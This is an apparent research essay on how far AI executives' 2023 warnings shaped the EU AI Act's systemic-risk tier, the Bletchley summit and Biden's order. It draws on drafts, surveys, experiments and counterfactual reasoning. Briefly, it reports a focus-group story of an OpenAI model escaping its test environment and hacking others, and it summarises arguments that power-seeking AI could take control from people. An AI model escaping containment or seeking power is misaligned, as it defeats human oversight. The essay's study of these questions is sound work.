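The EU nearly dropped its rules for foundation models in November 2023. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described this as a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies.

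It named two, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Aleph Alpha was Germany's best-known developer of language models. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had France's former digital minister Cédric O among its advisers. Both feared that heavy regulation would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors that already had more money, data and computing power.

The three governments set out their position in a joint paper. According to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Agence Europe reported that developers would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the models' intended uses. The law itself would focus on systems and their uses, as the Commission had first proposed, and companies would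 have some leeway over sanctions.

The opposition of France, Germany and Italy counts against the idea that the warnings drove the EU's rules. All three had joined the Bletchley Declaration at the start of the month and agreed that frontier models deserved particular attention. Less than three weeks later, they opposed binding rules on the same kind of model. Their ministers may have believed the warnings about catastrophe but cared more about two companies at home, or they may have thought codes of conduct were sufficient. In either case, the warnings were not enough to make the governments of the EU's three largest economies support binding rules.

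The best-known warnings came from the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, not those of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha is therefore evidence of how hard other companies pushed against any effect the warnings had, but not of the net effect of the three companies whose executives gave them.

### Where the systemic-risk tier came from

Spain, which held the Council presidency, looked for a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, merged the Council's article on general-purpose systems with Parliament's on foundation models. All developers of general-purpose models would have limited duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties much like those in the final Act, including reporting serious incidents.

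The draft contained two numerical tests, and meeting either would normally bring a model into the tier. Regulators would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Developers would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and could try to prove that their model was an exception.

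The figure of 10^26 had appeared four weeks earlier in Biden's executive order. Spain's drafters could have arrived at it independently. If they had picked at random among the five powers of ten from 10^23 to 10^27, they would have had a 20% chance of matching the American figure. If they were following the Americans, the chance might have been 90%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which would raise a 50% belief that they borrowed the figure to 82%. They might also have taken it from *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that seems to have influenced the American order. Whether they borrowed it from the order or the paper, the figure came from policy researchers and company staff, not from a chief executive's warning.

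The draft also reflects the resistance of the French, German and Italian governments. The presidency promised "only very limited obligations", and developers could show that they met them by following a code of practice. But the obligations would be law, and a developer that chose not to follow a code would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The three governments therefore got the codes they wanted, but not self-regulation.

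By 6 December the negotiators were also considering exempting open-source models from most of the duties, but not from those for systemic risk. Mistral, which had released its first model openly in September, stood to benefit.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) places the provisional agreement at the fifth trilogue, in December. In the last days of negotiation, the tier's threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached 10^26, so a tier based on computing power alone would have started with no known models in it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, just above the new threshold. A company lobbying for its own benefit would have preferred 10^26, so the change is evidence against the suspicion that the leading American companies wrote the tier to suit themselves. The lower threshold could have suited almost everyone else,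 since it gave Parliament a rule that covered the best-known model in the world and let France and Germany keep their own companies' much smaller models out of the tier.

This is inferred from who gained, and testimony could overturn it. Several people were close enough to the talks to know who asked for the lower figure. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, negotiated for the Council. Gabriele Mazzini had led the Commission's drafting team. Kai Zenner advised Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had signed the April letter. A detailed account from one of them would be stronger evidence than reasoning about motives, particularly if that person credited an opponent with the request.

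### How far the tier resembles the warnings

The tier is the part of the Act that most resembles the executives' warnings, because it sets special rules for the most capable models. The November draft bases its definition of these models on the idea that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers release them. People from OpenAI and Anthropic had made a very similar admission to officials in Washington and London. But the draft's definition of systemic risk is broad and rather commercial. It refers to harm to "products, capital and services" and to society as a whole, including national security and public health, and does not mention extinction or loss of control. The test based on business users is unrelated to catastrophe.

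Recital 110 of the final Act is much closer. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It also says that "international approaches" have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration uses the same phrase about control. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written it independently, so the EU's negotiators almost certainly took it from the declaration or from a text based on it.

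This is the clearest sign that the executives influenced the EU's law. Their private warnings were probably among the causes of the Bletchley summit, the summit produced the declaration, and a phrase from the declaration appears in a recital of the Act. But British officials and other governments chose the wording, and a recital explains a law without imposing any duty. This chain of influence accounts for the Act's description of the danger, but not for the threshold or the duty to report incidents, which Spain's drafters had already written into their text by 28 November.

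### Testing the claim

The claim that executives' warnings caused the EU to have rules for general-purpose AI at all fails its hoop test, because the French draft and the ambassadors' agreement both came before the warnings of 2023. Without those warnings, the EU would still have entered the trilogues with a Council position that covered general-purpose AI.

There is no good evidence that the warnings made the rules come sooner. Parliament's committees voted in May, later than they had planned the previous November, and the members' own letter suggests that they had reopened their text because of new technology. Von der Leyen asked for speed in September, but she would have wanted an agreement before the European elections of June 2024 anyway. If the warnings affected the Act's timing at all, they may have slowed it down by intensifying the argument over foundation models, which nearly delayed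 the Act past the elections.

The April letter is close to conclusive evidence that ChatGPT and the pause letter led to Parliament's duties for foundation models. The members mentioned no executive when they explained their reasons, though an executive's earlier remarks could have made them more receptive.

The systemic-risk tier, by contrast, passes the hoop test because it first appeared after the warnings. Most of the straw-in-the-wind evidence suggests some influence: von der Leyen's quotation, her officials' part in the drafting, the emphasis on the most capable models and the phrase from Bletchley. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because academics also signed the statement she quoted and helped develop the idea of regulating frontier models. The opposition of three governments that had just heard the warnings at Bletchley is evidence against it. No smoking-gun evidence links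 a chief executive's warning to the tier, and no doubly decisive evidence supports any account of its origin.

The warnings probably made it somewhat easier to argue for a special tier, and they helped supply the recital's language about control. The sources of the tier's working parts are easier to trace. The binding duties came from Parliament's insistence, the measure of computing power came from policy researchers, and the codes of practice were included for governments that wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that an EU regulation binds private companies directly, without further laws in each country. This made the tier more worth fighting over than a summit declaration, and OpenAI's known requests in that fight were for lighter duties.

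## Whether the executives' influence can be separated from that of ChatGPT, academics and campaigners

Dated drafts of the EU's rules can rule out some of the executives' warnings as causes. Far fewer documents are public for the Bletchley summit and Biden's order, so people who credit or dismiss the executives often rely on general arguments about who persuades governments. Researchers have tested parts of these arguments with experiments, surveys and interviews, but mostly on people with much less power than a prime minister.

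### The executives' credibility

One argument for the executives' influence starts from the idea that a warning carries more weight from some people than from others:

1. Listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker stands to lose by giving it.
2. The heads of AI companies stood to lose by saying that their technology might cause a catastrophe.
3. They could give the warning to presidents and prime ministers in person.
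4. Academics and campaigners lacked at least one of these advantages.
5. So governments took the danger more seriously than they would have if only academics and campaigners had described it.

The claim that the warnings appeared to go against the companies' interests has some support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down risks. An official who expected the same from AI companies would have found Altman's Senate testimony surprising. Swoboda and colleagues also think that talking up future dangers to distract people from present ones would be risky for a company, because it would probably lead to more regulation now.

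Critics did not think the executives sacrificed anything by giving warnings. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI published *High Anx-AI-ety*, suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would burden their rivals. An essay in Flux on "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" gave as one reason that executives give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the focus on extinction, questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then started warning about it. Pérez-Urbina studied executives' own texts and found that the executives commonly acknowledged risks only as a lead-in to proposing more technology.

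Some of the accusers had interests too. LeCun's employer released its models for others to build on, so strict licensing could have hurt it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. They question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, and cite LeCun as an example. Few of their interviewees mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One who did, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

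The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums, were accusing AI safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In 2023, critics had made much the same accusation against OpenAI, one of the groups' backers.

How much a warning influences an official depends on what the official believes about the speaker's motives, and those beliefs may be wrong. A minister will give a chief executive's warning of catastrophe much more weight if he thinks the executive would give it only if the danger were real than if he thinks the executive would give it anyway for publicity. Sunak treated the developers' warnings as a reason to take the risks seriously, but Bruce Reed, who led the work on Biden's order, had called Silicon Valley's chief executives irresponsible three years earlier. The argument from credibility may therefore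 hold for the British government but not for the American one.

The argument's weakest assumption is about academics. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which seems at least as great a sacrifice as anything the executives made, and he had already described the dangers to a British minister. The executives' clearer advantage was that they knew about unreleased models and could let governments test them. That gave officials a reason to listen even if they doubted the executives' motives.

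### ChatGPT as the cause of both

Another argument gives the credit to a product:

1. ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI.
2. It also gave the executives a reason to warn about AI and an audience for their warnings.
3. Politicians who were paying attention would have adopted the policies anyway.
4. So the warnings and the policies appeared together because ChatGPT led to both.

A Nature editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI and companies to invest in it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and that faster development then made people more worried. They also think the executives were prominent because of the power and resources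 they already had.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His job gives him no obvious reason to want this argument extended from investment to government policy, since that would make his employer's letter, as well as the executives, seem less influential.

News coverage supports the claim that ChatGPT drew attention to AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and their measure of danger-related language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Simply multiplying the two increases gives about a twelvefold rise in the amount of such language, nearly all of it from the greater volume of coverage. Readers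 would have seen far more talk of danger in the spring of 2023 even if journalists had been no more inclined to write about it.

A survey of politicians shows a similar change. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. If the samples were random, the overall rise of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about six points either way. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

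Few of these officials are likely to have had a private briefing from Altman or Amodei, so the survey suggests that politicians could come to favour regulation without one. But many of them answered the second survey in the weeks when Altman testified and the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, and they could have read about both in the news. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT. A local official's general support for regulation is also very different from a president's decision to sign a particular order.

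The usual reply is that ChatGPT's visibility explains why politicians paid attention to AI but not why they worried about catastrophe. The chatbot wrote poems and school essays, so someone who tried it might have thought about cheating, jobs and disinformation. The local officials mostly expected harms of that kind: 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. If attention alone had shaped the Bletchley summit, its agenda would probably have been closer to these concerns.

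Something else must have directed British attention to frontier models. A month after the summit, *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023), a position paper critical of the event, said it was "reasonable to suspect" that major technology companies had strongly influenced its focus on long-term risks. The paper gave no evidence for this, and academics and campaigners were also trying to draw attention to those risks.

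The reply is limited, because some people could have begun to worry about catastrophe after seeing the technology itself. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and a politician who compared the two might have wondered what the next few models would do. Still, ChatGPT explains Biden's order better than the summit. Most of the order deals with fraud, discrimination, jobs and other harms that an ordinary user or a civil rights group might have raised.

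### Academics' ideas and executives' names

Academics and campaigners may deserve most of the credit for the government response, with the executives contributing only their names. The argument is that, long before 2023, researchers had developed the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, and campaigners then turned it into short public statements and policy proposals. The executives signed a statement that a campaign group had organised, and governments adopted ideas that researchers had worked out.

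The history of the ideas fits this account. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that an AI system would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that a system with the wrong goals might take control away from people. The works he cites include a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which is older than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, Nick Bostrom's writings of 2012 and 2014, Stuart Russell's 2019 book and a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. Thorstad thinks this reasoning fails to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity, but he notes that such concerns have played an increasing role in policy and gives Sunak's summit as an example.

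Academics also led the newspaper debate about AI in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. The other four had authors from both companies and universities. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, which the researchers distinguish from hypothetical and existential ones. More debate about AI therefore didn't bring a shift towards catastrophic risks, even with academics in the lead.

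A count of authors can't show whom politicians read or believed. Newspapers may prefer professors for opinion articles, and a chief executive who can meet a prime minister has little need to write one. News reporters may also favour different people than opinion editors do. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research that found American and British news favoured AI experts from industry over academics.

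Crediting the academics with the ideas doesn't explain why governments took them up in 2023. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been in print for nine years by then. If a good argument from academics had been enough, some government might have held a summit sooner. The executives' support or ChatGPT may have made the difference, but the delay doesn't show which of them mattered. The executives also weren't the only ones to publicly support the warnings, since academics signed the Statement on AI Risk too.

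The people who wrote a text may have had less effect than those who persuaded a minister to read it. The argument therefore explains the content of a policy better than it explains why a government acted. For example, it explains the reporting threshold in Biden's order, a figure that policy researchers had already published, better than Sunak's decision to hold a summit.

### Experiments on legislators

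An experiment can separate influences that arrived together in 2023, because the researcher decides who receives which message. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* summarises one they ran with a think tank in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. They emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy and measured how far the offices engaged with the emails. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* explains that some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others described the organisation's background. Stories were as effective as expert information at getting offices to engage.

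This result weakens the idea that executives influenced politicians mainly through their technical knowledge. A vivid account of what AI might do may be enough to get a politician's attention, whoever provides it. But the experiment varied the type of message, not the sender, and no email came from the head of an AI company. A legislative office that responds to an email has also done much less than a government that organises a summit. The experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT could not have affected the result, but the early date also makes the result harder to apply to 2023, when politicians were already hearing about AI every day.

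The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment that is closer to a private briefing. He told the Niskanen Center in an interview that he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills in their briefing with their positions on the rest, and compare briefed and unbriefed legislators' positions on the same bill. The interview's title, "policymakers follow informed expertise", suggests that the briefings made a difference. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) explains that political scientists had often assumed that information affects legislators' support for a policy but had little direct evidence.

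The experiment makes it more believable that Sunak could have changed his mind after one meeting, but it can't show that he did. Zelizer briefed legislators on existing bills, on behalf of a group they knew. State legislators also have few staff to provide a second opinion, whereas a prime minister has scientific advisers, intelligence agencies and the civil service. But few of Sunak's officials could have told him what the companies' unreleased models could do.

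### Experiments on the public

Warnings can also reach politicians through voters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each group read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

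Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the bigger worry in every group.

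These results suggest that warnings of extinction can add to people's fears without replacing the ones they already have. A government that heard both kinds of warning might write a policy that covers both, as Biden did. But the experiments measured ordinary people's opinions immediately after they read the headlines. They also varied what people read but not who gave the warning, so they can't show whether Altman's name made a difference.

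These warnings may not have alarmed the public enough for voters to put much pressure on politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. In their test with 1,063 people, existential risk was the worst-performing theme. If that was also true in 2023, the executives probably influenced governments more through direct contact than by alarming voters.

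To measure how much the speaker matters, a researcher would ideally give similar people the same warning and change only the speaker's name. The experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) instead gave each of 111 AI experts one of four texts, including a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell and a warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Russell and Joy made different arguments in different words, so any difference in the experts' reactions could be due to the text as easily as to its author. The groups were also small, with only about 28 experts for each text.

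*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) uses a more relevant method but covers a less relevant subject. The researchers showed 1,601 participants a message about a policy, telling some that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about its source. The labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed people's support for the policy. People may care less about the source of an argument than one might think. But the result may not apply to Altman, who, unlike an unnamed policy expert, is famous and had an apparent reason to keep quiet.

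*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese experiment that directly compares AI companies with scientists as sources of information about AI risks. In it, 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at an invented post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post had 12 versions, each combining one of six sources (an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator) with either a visible or an invisible kind of risk. Zhang measured how believable people found the post, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science.

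With about 106 people for each source, a simple comparison of scientists and companies would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The experiment can show whether the public believes one source more than another, which is the first step in the argument from credibility, but not whether a company's warning changes government policy. "AI companies" is also a vaguer source than a particular chief executive speaking in person.

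The most direct test of the executives' own names is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, in which American focus groups used dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. In July 2026 they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

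Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the story may not account for all of the improvement. The consultancy didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. By 2026 the audience had also heard executives' warnings for three years, whereas in the spring of 2023 the warnings were still new. Perhaps the most useful finding is that participants in July supported all six of the policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that people can want regulation for other reasons without an executive frightening them first.

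### Interviews with policy experts

Experts who watch companies lobby can describe influence that an experiment would miss. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss and how they see it) as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in nine, and executives' status in seven.

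The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence of the executives' influence than it first appears, because the agenda that the interviewees described was mostly hostile to regulation. Companies told officials that America had to win a race with China, or that safety rules would hold back innovation. Some executives assured officials that the people who build AI aren't afraid of it. If this kind of agenda-setting worked, it pushed against the policies of 2023, as OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels did.

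The comments about status are more relevant to the warnings. An employee of a European think tank said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may adopt an executive's views for that reason. That would help explain why so many officials in Washington were willing to meet Altman, but status would have helped an executive who wanted no regulation just as much.

The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the counts may partly reflect the list. The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often it changed a decision. Kevin Wei, who conducted the interviews, was a fellow at RAND, which had recommended provisions for Biden's order. Because the interviews were about industry, they can't show whether companies had more influence than research organisations such as RAND.

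Most of the interviewees didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. But *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes that influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Both findings concern the industry's power in general. A company may have a lot of power over AI policy even if its chief executive's remarks about extinction didn't affect that policy.

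*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings, held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman. A close reading of the testimony can show which assumptions about AI the senators and witnesses shared and whether those assumptions suited the industry, but not what executives told senators in private. The hearings are also limited evidence about the origins of Biden's order, because the Senate did not write it.

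### Ten weeks in the spring of 2023

Another approach is to count how often politicians or journalists mentioned AI before and after a warning. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. But that rise combines the effects of ChatGPT, all the warnings and anything else that changed between the two years.

Some polls have no earlier figure for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the Statement on AI Risk. The poll doesn't show how many would have agreed before the executives signed the statement.

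Weekly counts would be more precise, but they would still be hard to interpret because the events came so close together. The pause letter reached the news on 29 March, and Sunak announced the summit ten weeks later, on 7 June. The invented figures below, for how many times British politicians mentioned AI catastrophe each week, illustrate the difficulty.

| Week beginning | Invented mentions | Events that week |
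|---|---:|---|
| 17 April | 10 | European parliamentarians' letter |
| 24 April | 10 | |
| 1 May | 20 | Hinton's announcement; White House meeting |
| 8 May | 20 | |
| 15 May | 40 | Altman's testimony; start of the G7 summit |
| 22 May | 40 | Downing Street meeting |
| 29 May | 60 | Statement on AI Risk |

If politicians react within days, the Statement on AI Risk added 20 mentions, Altman's testimony or the G7 summit added another 20, and Hinton or the White House meeting added the other 10. If they take two weeks, the parliamentarians' letter added 10 mentions, Hinton or the White House meeting added 20, and Altman or the G7 added 20. Any effect of the Statement on AI Risk would then appear only in the week of 12 June, after Sunak's announcement. The counts don't show which delay is right, and different politicians probably took different amounts of time to react.

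The effects may not add up in this way. Journalists may have covered the Statement on AI Risk so widely because Hinton and Altman had already made the subject news, in which case part of the statement's effect depended on theirs. Private warnings don't appear in the counts until somebody acts on them. No choice of dates can separate the effect of the executives who signed the statement from that of the academics who signed it, because the Center for AI Safety published their names together.

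Public warnings reached every government on the same day, so comparing countries doesn't separate their influence from that of ChatGPT, academics and campaigners. Private briefings reached only some governments, so a researcher could compare those that received one with those that did not. But executives were most likely to meet governments that were already interested in AI, which were also the most likely to act without a briefing.

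## What would have happened without the warnings

We can't observe how governments would have responded to AI in 2023 if Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not issued warnings. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have followed, or they can look for real cases that resemble it but lack the cause. Real cases usually differ in other ways too. An imagined case can be identical in every other respect, but the argument about it is only as good as the general principles and historical facts that support it.

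### Rules for imagining a different 2023

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for judging counterfactuals:

- Say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question.
- Make assumptions that are consistent with one another and with the change.
- Alter as few well-established facts as possible, which they call the minimal-rewrite rule.
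- Rely on well-supported theories of how people and governments behave.
- Respect well-supported statistical patterns.
- Use only principles that also make predictions one can check in the real world.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, treats the last three rules as one, because a theory has to fit the statistics and make checkable predictions before it counts as well supported. His additional advice includes keeping the chain of events short. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 41% chance.

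Levy prefers changes that nearly happened, such as Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassin missing him in 1914. Silence from the three executives meets this standard fairly well. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google went to the same White House meeting as Altman and Amodei but did not sign the Statement on AI Risk, so the head of a leading AI company could easily have chosen not to sign it. A world in which the three had never worried about catastrophe meets the standard much less well, because Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, and the company might not have existed otherwise.

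It therefore matters how the executives come to be silent. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have had bread if his children had eaten the oatmeal, but not if he hadn't gone shopping. He solves this by imagining the kitchen without oatmeal but otherwise unchanged. For 2023, one can similarly suppose that in January lawyers advised each of the three executives never to mention catastrophe, in case someone quoted him in court. The executives took the advice but kept their beliefs, companies and appointments, and their staff could still speak and publish.

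Changing one thing about the past can change others. Fearon's example is the theory that the First World War happened because European leaders believed that attacking first gave a great advantage. Stephen Van Evera, who defended the theory, imagined leaders who knew that defence was stronger, and concluded that they would have mobilised more slowly and probably kept the peace. Scott Sagan objected that countries with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to war in a different way. Fearon thinks this is the right kind of objection, because a critic has to show that the change would have altered something else that mattered. It does not help to object that the leaders could not have believed anything else.

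The policies of 2023 were connected in a similar way. Biden's staff prepared for the Bletchley summit, and the EU's negotiators borrowed a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Anyone who considers what Britain would have done without the summit therefore also has to consider how its absence would have affected Washington and Brussels.

If one event doesn't happen, another can also lead to the same outcome. People often attribute American escalation in Vietnam to the Vietcong attack on a base at Pleiku in 1965. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, then the president's national security adviser, as saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If the executives had said nothing at Downing Street, another warning might have had the same effect on Sunak a few weeks later.

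### Not signing, silence and denial

If the three executives had declined to sign the Statement on AI Risk but otherwise acted as they did, Hinton, Bengio and Russell would still have signed. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind might well have signed too, since two senior people at Microsoft signed without Nadella. Journalists could then still have reported that leading figures inside the companies feared extinction. They might have mentioned the missing chief executives, but the statement became the most quoted warning of the year even without Nadella and Pichai.

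The effect on the summit would depend on which account of the Downing Street meeting is right. Sunak remembers the executives warning him in person. If he is right, their signatures on the declaration hardly mattered to his decision. According to TIME's sources, he raised the danger himself because the executives had signed. If they are right, he might have talked to the executives only about the economy had they not signed.

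If the executives had said nothing about catastrophe in public or in private, others could still have raised the risk. Academics knew the arguments, and journalists could have quoted Altman's 2015 blog post, as Senator Blumenthal did. Company staff could have told officials how little they understood their own models. But they all had less access to the people in charge. Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister, while the three executives warned the prime minister.

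At Altman's Senate hearing, Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, which suggests how the public would have noticed if executives had not warned about AI's dangers. If Altman had talked only about jobs, some of the next day's stories would probably have been about what he was avoiding. Silence in private meetings would have been harder to notice. A minister who asked about extinction and got an answer about productivity might have felt reassured, or might have wondered what the executives were hiding.

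Outright denial of the danger by AI executives would have made the most news. Altman would have been contradicting his own blog, and Amodei the purpose of his company, in the same month that Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Some employees would probably have resigned or talked to reporters. Ministers who preferred light regulation would have had a good excuse to do nothing, though others might have distrusted the denials because tobacco companies had made similar ones. Companies that denied the danger would also have had little reason to let governments test their models for safety. Denial could have prevented the summit or prompted one, but this scenario differs so much from what happened in 2023 that there is little basis for saying which.

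### Warnings before ChatGPT

Fearon writes that to show one cause mattered more than another, a researcher has to compare at least two further scenarios, each with one of the causes but not the other. For 2023, these are a world with warnings but no ChatGPT and one with ChatGPT but no warnings, and both have rough historical parallels.

Prominent people warned about AI for years before ChatGPT. In 2014 Elon Musk called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate it before it was too late. In 2015 Altman described the danger in one post and called for government regulation in another. Neither man got much of a response. In October 2016 an Obama White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee regarded such concerns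 as a distraction.

This is good evidence that warnings from famous technology executives were not enough. Altman and Musk gave much the same message as the executives of 2023, to many of the same institutions. But the technology was far weaker, so officials had less reason to believe them. The two men also spoke with less authority, because neither was warning about his own product. Altman was running Y Combinator when he wrote his posts, before OpenAI existed, and Musk was best known for cars and rockets. The comparison therefore can't show what the warnings added once ChatGPT had made the danger easier to imagine.

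### China's rules on generative AI

China is the closest example of a country that felt ChatGPT's influence without the warnings. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, but its success set off a race among Chinese companies, and Baidu presented a rival chatbot in March 2023. The heads of these companies had run no comparable campaign about extinction. On 11 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules for generative AI, five weeks before Altman's Senate testimony and seven weeks before the Statement on AI Risk. The final rules took effect on 15 August, before Britain, the United States or the EU had adopted any of the three policies studied here.

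A government could therefore regulate chatbots within months without company heads warning of catastrophe. The Chinese rules made providers responsible for what their systems produced, required lawful training data and content consistent with "core socialist values", and imposed security assessments on services that could sway public opinion. But they had no provisions on the dangers executives had warned about, such as AI escaping human control or helping people to build weapons.

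China and the democracies faced the sudden popularity of chatbots in the same year, but under different political systems. China's internet regulator had its own reasons to control chatbots' output, and it could build on its existing rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Democracies would not have written the same rules. Still, China's example suggests that without the warnings, governments might have responded to ChatGPT mainly by regulating its output. Much of Biden's order fits that pattern, including its provisions on fraud, discrimination and labelling, but the Bletchley summit does not.

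### The United States in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, although the same three men still ran their companies and far more people were using ChatGPT than in 2023. The warnings also continued, and in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI turning out very badly at 25%. Sunak told Tools and Weapons he thought the new administration saw anything that looked like a safety concern as "somehow antithetical to the growth and the opportunities of AI".

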